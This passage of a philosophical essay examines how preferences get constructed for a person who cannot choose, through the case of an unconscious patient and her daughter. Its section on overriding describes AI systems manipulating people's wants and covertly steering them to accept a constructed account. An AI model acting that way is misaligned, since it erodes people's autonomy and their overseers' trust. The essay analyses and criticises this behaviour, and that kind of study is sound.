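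A commitment is also easy to undo. Chang says that a person can withdraw one a moment later by ceasing to will it. Leaving can still be expensive, she notes, as with alimony, because other people may have come to rely on the commitment. But those costs come from other people's expectations. The commitment itself no longer binds someone who has withdrawn it, so she can't use it to judge whether she was right to stop. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that powers to create reasons by willing "seem mysterious".

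### Choices that change the chooser

Sometimes a person later approves of her choice because the choice has changed her. L. A. Paul discusses such cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has it and it changes what she cares about. Her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

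In this invented example, a woman is deciding whether to have a child. The numbers measure how good her life would be with and without one, by her current values and by the values she would have as a parent.

| Values used | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 4 | 6 |
| Her values as a parent | 9 | 2 |

If a woman stays childless and her values don't change, she will think she chose correctly, rating childlessness 6 and having a child 4. If she has a child, her values will change and she will think that choice was correct, rating having a child 9 and childlessness 2. She can't just compare the 9 with the 6, because the two sets of values may not use the same scale. She also can't know about the 9 beforehand, since it depends on an experience she hasn't had.

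Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life would be like and who she would become. She can at least consider this question with her present values. But she may find that she is both curious about parenthood and afraid of it, and be no closer to an answer.

In Paul's cases, the change usually comes from the experience, whereas for Chang it comes from the decision itself. Elena's treatment would change her as the experiences in Paul's cases do, except that it would return her to roughly the values she had before she met Daniel. If she woke up glad to be alive, that would therefore be poor evidence that the Elena who loved him would have been right to accept the treatment.

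### Whether a decision without a guide is arbitrary

If the student's reasons really had run out, his decision seems as arbitrary as a coin toss. Sartre answers by comparing moral choice to painting. No rule tells an artist which picture to paint, yet nobody calls a Picasso irresponsible for that reason. We can judge the picture once it exists, partly by whether it is coherent. Sartre adds that not choosing is also a choice. If the student had kept putting off his decision, he would have spent the war at home with his mother.

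The comparison is attractive, but it is more useful for judging a choice afterwards than for making one. Chang has the better answer, because in her account reasons still matter after they have failed to settle the choice. A shopper has no reason to take the left-hand can that doesn't apply equally to the other. The student, by contrast, could cite his mother's despair or his brother's death to explain his choice, though he couldn't explain why he gave one more weight than the other.

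Chang imagines a very poor mother and her exact double, who begin with the same reasons. Each can keep her only child or give him up to a loving, wealthy family. One keeps him because of how much he matters to her, and the other gives him up because of the life he would have. If nothing explains why they differ, the difference looks like luck. If something in their upbringing explains it, the women seem to have done less themselves to make who they are. Chang thinks that such differences express who people are, but her case rests largely on a pretheoretical conviction that we play some active part in making ourselves who we are. Each woman's decision is more than a coin toss because she stood for something she had reason to care about, but neither could say that the other had made a mistake.

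### Passive and active ethics

Carlsmith, who doubts that any idealised self has the authority to settle a person's values, borrows from Chang a contrast between *passive* and *active* ethics. In passive ethics, a person treats what she should value as already fixed, so that she has to find it and conform to it. Moral realists think of moral facts this way, and many people who reject such facts think the same way about what an imagined, wiser version of themselves would value. In active ethics, some of a person's choices help create the standard for what she should value.

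He shows what can go wrong with the passive approach by supposing that a person should do whatever she would do with full information. If she already has full information, she should do whatever she would do in her actual situation. But when she asks what she would do, the answer is that she would try to do what she should. Even though she knows everything, she can alternate between these two questions forever unless at some point she decides.

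Carlsmith notes that a theory of idealisation that relies on desires could escape this problem, because desires can arise without anyone choosing them. But even then, a person need not accept the result. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. On this view, imagined selves are advisers, and each person decides how far to trust them.

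Carlsmith admits that he can't fully explain how a choice that follows no standard differs from an arbitrary one, though he notes that, unlike picking, it need not leave the person indifferent. Chang's theory explains part of the difference, but it relies on a power to create reasons that remains hard to explain. Even without that power, the active view seems right about people like the student. He had to act, his values allowed both options, and whichever he took would become part of what he cared about.

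Elena is unconscious, so she can't do any of this. Marta could try to predict what her mother would commit herself to, but if treatment and refusal are on a par for Elena, her values don't determine which she would choose, though her mood that week might. Even a correct prediction would describe a commitment that Elena has not made. Elena once committed herself to Daniel, which gives her a reason to stay alive for him and a reason not to forget him. Marta can take a stand on which of these matters more, but on Chang's account she would be creating a reason for herself, not for her mother.

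## Procedures that settle a case on someone's behalf

Marta can't create her mother's reasons for her, but she still has to give the doctors an answer. That answer will be partly Marta's own construction, because Elena's values allow both treatment and refusal. Some answers would still be plainly worse than others. If Marta misread the prognosis or forgot about Daniel, other people could tell her that she had reasoned badly, even if they didn't know the right answer. It is harder to say what makes one answer better than another when both are based on accurate facts and account for everything Elena cared about.

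### Armstrong's recipe

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a procedure for turning everything a person wants into a single *utility function*, which assigns a number to every possible world according to how good it is by her standards. He meant it for an AI to use. Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, the procedure starts from what people want now, so a selfish person would get a selfish utility function.

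Armstrong's procedure starts with *partial preferences*. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, as when someone wishes she were rich rather than poor, or avoids an alley because she might get mugged there. Armstrong looks for these comparisons in a person's mental models of the world and weights each by how strongly she feels about it. He grants that treating them as her preferences is a normative assumption.

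Nobody has enough of these comparisons in mind at one time to cover every possible world. Armstrong would therefore ask the person short hypothetical questions, and keep them short because long questioning can create preferences that she didn't have before. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Group the partial preferences that concern similar things, and extend each group to situations the person has never considered.
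2. Put the groups on a common scale.
3. Raise or lower their weights according to her preferences about her own preferences.
4. Add everything up.

The first step relies on associations. Someone who likes "natural" products may have no idea what the word would mean in a very different world, but she probably associates it with health and tradition, which are easier to extend. Elena associated independence with both managing her own affairs and knowing her own past, and the treatment would separate the two. A reader objected that extending a preference can require solving a hard philosophical problem, since a person who values happy experiences may not know how to tell whether an unfamiliar physical system has any. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet do that.

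The third step gives a person some control over the result. If Elena wished that she worried less about being a burden, the worry would count for less. But such wishes don't automatically override other preferences. A vague desire to live up to some ideal, for example, might not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. A preference for simple preferences is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. To prevent such loops, Armstrong ranks preferences about preferences in levels and lets each one affect only the levels below it.

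Armstrong acknowledges that some of the choices are the designer's. For instance, he would give less weight to people's feelings about extreme or unfamiliar situations, even very strong ones. Elena's horror at forgetting Daniel would therefore count for less, although she never agreed to the rule. He describes the method as constructive and based on a few arbitrary choices, and hopes that different versions would all avoid disasters. Trying the procedure on an invented agent in *Full toy model for preference learning* led him to think there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

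Another reader concluded that once someone has specified the procedure, there are no "actual preferences" left to check its result against. Armstrong preferred to say that people have no *consistent* preferences, and that the AI looks for a good approximation to the inconsistent ones they do have.

His hope of avoiding disasters is reasonable, but that is a low standard. Two versions of the procedure can both rule out the useless operation and still lead to different conclusions about whether Elena should live.

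### Adding up Elena's concerns

Suppose Marta scores treatment and refusal on three things that mattered to her mother. The first two columns of numbers are her scores. In the last two, she has rescaled each concern so that the worse option gets 0 and the better one gets 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

| Concern | Treatment | Refusal | Treatment, rescaled | Refusal, rescaled |
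|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying alive | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeping her memories | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparing her family | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 1 | 2 |

Treatment wins 12 to 11 on the raw scores, but refusal wins 2 to 1 on the rescaled ones. Marta hasn't changed her mind about anything Elena cared about, since in both columns treatment is better for survival and refusal is better for the other two concerns.

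Adding raw scores makes sense only if a point means the same thing for every concern. Marta would have to believe that the gap between life and death mattered to her mother exactly ten-sixths as much as the gap between losing and keeping her memories. If Marta had given the memories 8 points instead of 6, refusal would have won by 13 to 12.

Rescaling stops a concern from dominating because somebody gave it large numbers, but it discards information about how much is at stake. With only two options, it amounts to giving each concern one vote. Sparing the family would get a full vote even if its scores for the two options were 5 and 4.9. The result also depends on how Marta groups the concerns. If she divided "staying alive" into being alive and running her own life, treatment would win both parts and the vote would be tied at 2 to 2.

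Rescaling can even make the result depend on an option that nobody would choose. Imagine that the hospital also has an older drug, which would save Elena but erase forty years. Marta gives it 10 for survival, −18 for memories and −7 for the family. The range of scores for memories is now 24 points and the range for the family is 12, so the original treatment's rescaled scores become

1 + 18/24 + 9/12 = 2.5.

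Refusal still gets 2 and the older drug gets 1. Adding a terrible drug to the options has reversed the ranking of the other two.

Marta can't use Elena's values to choose a scale, because Elena never settled how much of her marriage she would give up to stay alive. Armstrong suggests looking for partial preferences that already contain such trade-offs, but Elena's life contains none of the right kind. She kept her flat, which showed that she would give up some help and company for independence, but that is little evidence of how she would trade memories for survival. The scale therefore has to supply the comparison that Elena never made. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values have no common measure.

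Asking Elena in advance how much she valued each thing might not have helped. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, about 800 patients at family practices rated how important various goals would be to them if they were seriously ill. Living as long as possible and suffering as little as possible both had a median rating of 10 out of 10. If they had recognised that they might have to sacrifice one goal for the other, patients who rated one highly should have tended to rate the other lower, but the two ratings were only weakly related.

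The choice of scale also matters with real patients. Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005), in *Making Better Decisions*, describe a study of 63 men aged 55 to 75 who evaluated the possible results of prostate cancer treatment in two ways. They rated each state of health on a scale from death to perfect health, and they said how many years in that state they would trade for a shorter life in perfect health. The researchers fed both sets of answers into a model that recommended either surgery or watchful waiting. The two sets led to different recommendations for between 21% and 52% of the men, depending on how severe the researchers assumed the cancer was. In an earlier study of 60 doctors who considered treatments for heart disease, a similar change of method altered the recommendation for 60% of them.

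### Fit with the life, then the best justification

Marta could stop adding and try to understand her mother's life as a whole. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed a theory of this kind for judges, which he called *constructive interpretation*. A judge facing a new case first looks for principles that fit the statutes and past decisions well enough. If several do, she chooses the one that provides the best moral justification for the law as a whole. Dworkin compared this to a novel that several people write in turn, each of whom has to continue the earlier chapters and make the whole book as good as it can be.

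Under the first requirement, Marta couldn't describe her mother as someone who cared little for Daniel, or who would accept any humiliation to live a little longer. This improves on a bare sum because Marta must be able to explain her weights by pointing to things that Elena did.

But at least two interpretations fit. Elena moved house, changed jobs and married after she had stopped expecting to. Marta could see her as a woman who kept starting again and could do so once more, or as one who finally found the life she wanted and would not have wanted to live on once she no longer knew it. Marta must then decide which interpretation shows her mother's life at its best, which requires relying on her own view of what makes a life good. Dworkin accepted that judges have to use their own moral convictions in the same way.

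Dworkin also thought that hard legal cases almost always have a right answer, since a mature legal system contains so many decisions that two interpretations will rarely tie. That argument is less convincing for one woman who has made no past decisions about memory loss. John Finnis, another legal philosopher, objected that fit and moral merit have no common measure, so looking for the interpretation that is best on both is like looking for the novel that is shortest and most romantic. If Finnis is right, Dworkin's method has a version of Marta's problem with scales.

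Marta also risks flattering Elena. A judge has good reason to present the law in its best light, because the state will use force to impose her decision. But Elena had no duty to be admirable, so if she was more timid than Marta's best interpretation suggests, Marta should not describe her as brave to make the interpretation more appealing.

### A building code

Other researchers have tried to regulate how people construct preferences without prescribing the answer. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) calls for a "building code". A real building code forbids faults that would make a building collapse, but it lets the architect decide what to build. The paper likewise describes faults that can occur while people construct their values and offers guidelines for reducing them.

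They add that the code should depend on whether the purpose is prediction or design. Someone predicting what Elena would say to a hurried surgeon should reproduce the hurry, because it would affect her answer, but someone helping her reach a good decision should remove it.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that rationality doesn't require anyone to have a ready-made preference about everything, so constructing one is not a mistake in itself. Responding to wording isn't always a mistake either. People are more likely to describe a new medical treatment by its survival rate if it saves more patients than the old one, so a listener can reasonably take that description as evidence that it does. The paper proposes that responding to wording is a mistake when a change of wording alters someone's choice more than it reasonably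 alters her beliefs.

Suppose a doctor tells Marta that the treatment "would save her life", and she wants it more because she infers that he expects a good recovery. Her response is sensible if he does expect one. If she already knew the prognosis in detail and the phrase still changed her answer, something other than information influenced her. This test is useful because it detects a bad influence without assuming that either answer is correct. But two people could pass it and still disagree about how much Elena's marriage should count.

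*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tried to put the code into practice by testing a training procedure on two people who managed oyster habitats. They practised the methods on a familiar decision before turning to the real one. When people choose, they tend to give too much weight to whatever seems most important, and the training was meant to reduce this tendency. The study of road safety programmes had found the same tendency. The managers' final weights seemed free of it, but two people are too few to show that the procedure works in general.

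### Changing the person to suit the answer

Whoever constructs an answer for someone may also be able to change her until she agrees with it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a computer system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. An observer who looks only at behaviour can't object to this conclusion, because a complete description of what people do includes what they do when manipulated.

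Their definition of *overriding* therefore refers to what the person wants. If a planner and a reward function R are used to explain her behaviour, an AI's action overrides R when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that she ends up far short of the best result as measured by R. An informative advertisement can help someone get what she wants, while a manipulative one makes her behave as if she wanted something else.

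Even an AI that was trying to serve her could have a reason to do this. Suppose it gives a small probability ε to the idea that some new set of wants, R′, would be genuinely hers after it had instilled them. If it leaves a perfectly rational person alone, it expects her to achieve the best possible total under R. If it changes her, it expects

ε × (best total under R′) + (1 − ε) × (total under R if she pursues R′).

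Suppose the best total under R is 50, and the best total under R′, which is very easy to satisfy, is 100. If pursuing R′ would reduce her total under R only to 49.8, and ε is 0.01, the AI expects 1 + 49.3 = 50.3 from changing her. It gains by making her want things that are easy to satisfy, although it is 99% sure that these wants aren't hers. If a person is not fully rational, the AI can gain without betting on R′, by making her pursue R flawlessly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served people's preferences would "take control away from an irrational human".

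They also admit that the definition has no neutral starting point. An AI that merely failed to make someone perfectly rational would count as overriding her, and the mathematics does not yet represent her mental integrity or her right to run her own life.

Elena's case shows another limit of the definition. Suppose a doctor woke her and talked her into the treatment. He would have helped her if R ranked treatment above refusal, and overridden her if R ranked refusal higher. But if she had no ranking of the two when she woke, there is nothing to measure her regret against. We could use the definition to condemn him for talking her into the useless operation, but not to judge him for swaying her choice between treatment and refusal, where she would be easiest to influence.

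Armstrong expects that people would reject almost any account of their preferences that a machine presented to them. He suggests involving them in constructing it. He also suggests that if the designers were confident that the result was safe, they might want the AI to steer people subtly towards accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less and might rebel more. Even if nobody found out, the steering would remove some evidence that the procedure had described a person's preferences correctly, because her agreement doesn't count as evidence if the AI produced it.

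*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence what people want, and tries to limit how far and how fast they do it. At each moment, one compares the preferences a person is likely to have with the AI against those she would be likely to have otherwise:

influence = distance (expected preferences with the AI, expected preferences under a baseline).

The proposal limits how much the AI can influence a person, both at any one moment and in total over time. It adds four other constraints. The AI should not set her immediate wants against her deeper values, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. She should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back on it. When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

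All this depends on a baseline that designers have to choose. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that for an educational system it might be a human tutor, since learning nothing would be a strange ideal. If Elena woke with no view about the treatment, the baseline might be that she still had none. Any conversation that helped her decide, even a good one, would then count as influence. Looking back wouldn't help either, since she would have forgotten the marriage.

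A stricter rule, which *Constructive Alignment* attributes to Micah Carroll and colleagues, permits only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every reward function under consideration. Inaction always satisfies the rule, so the rule will often recommend it. That may be sensible for a system that recommends videos, but for Elena inaction means death within days. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that its own constraints are "not uniquely correct" and reflect normative choices.

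### What safeguards can do

The most obvious safeguard is to ask the person. *Clarifying Values*, a 2021 review of randomised trials, examined 43 methods of helping patients work out what matters to them. With these methods, about four fewer patients per hundred made choices that conflicted with their values. The most successful approach was multicriteria decision analysis, in which people typically score their options on several concerns and weigh the concerns against one another.

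That is much like Marta's table, except that the patient fills it in. Even if she decides on the spot how much memory counts against survival, she has the authority to do so, and she can change the weighting if the total looks wrong to her. The measured benefit is small, though, and it's hard to know whether a method has helped people follow values they already had or helped create the values that researchers then compare with their choices. Asking the patient also can't help Elena now. Marta can ask Daniel what he remembers, but his reply will reflect his own hopes as well as his wife's.

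She could instead report the range of answers. If she multiplies the raw survival score by k and leaves the others unchanged, treatment wins when

10k + 2 > 11, or k > 0.9.

This is more useful than either total. It shows the family that the result depends on how much survival counts, and that reducing that weight by just over a tenth would reverse it. "12 to 11" alone leaves this out, and a computer that reported only "treatment" would leave out even more. The range can also mislead people, since it covers only the variations someone thought to try. It gives the doctors no instruction either, so Marta would still have to choose a value of k.

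When an answer is uncertain, it often makes sense to prefer a reversible choice. A hospital can start a treatment for a limited time and stop if it does no good. Neither of Elena's options is reversible. Arguing for treatment because a living Elena could make further choices gives extra weight to survival, which is one of the concerns in dispute. Keeping options open is a good rule when it means giving up little, but here Elena would lose her marriage as she knew it.

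The last safeguard is to disclose the assumptions. When Marta says only that her mother "would have wanted the treatment", she seems to be reporting a choice that Elena had effectively made. She could say instead that her mother's values allowed either answer, and that she decided to give survival its full weight. Daniel could then challenge that decision without accusing her of not knowing her mother. He might point out that she had counted his grief under "sparing her family" but had left out his wish to keep his wife alive.

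Disclosure doesn't make an assumption correct, and a long list of technical choices can discourage people from questioning any of them. Disclosure also makes things harder for Marta, who could no longer tell herself that she had only passed on a message. But it is the only safeguard she can fully apply without her mother's help.
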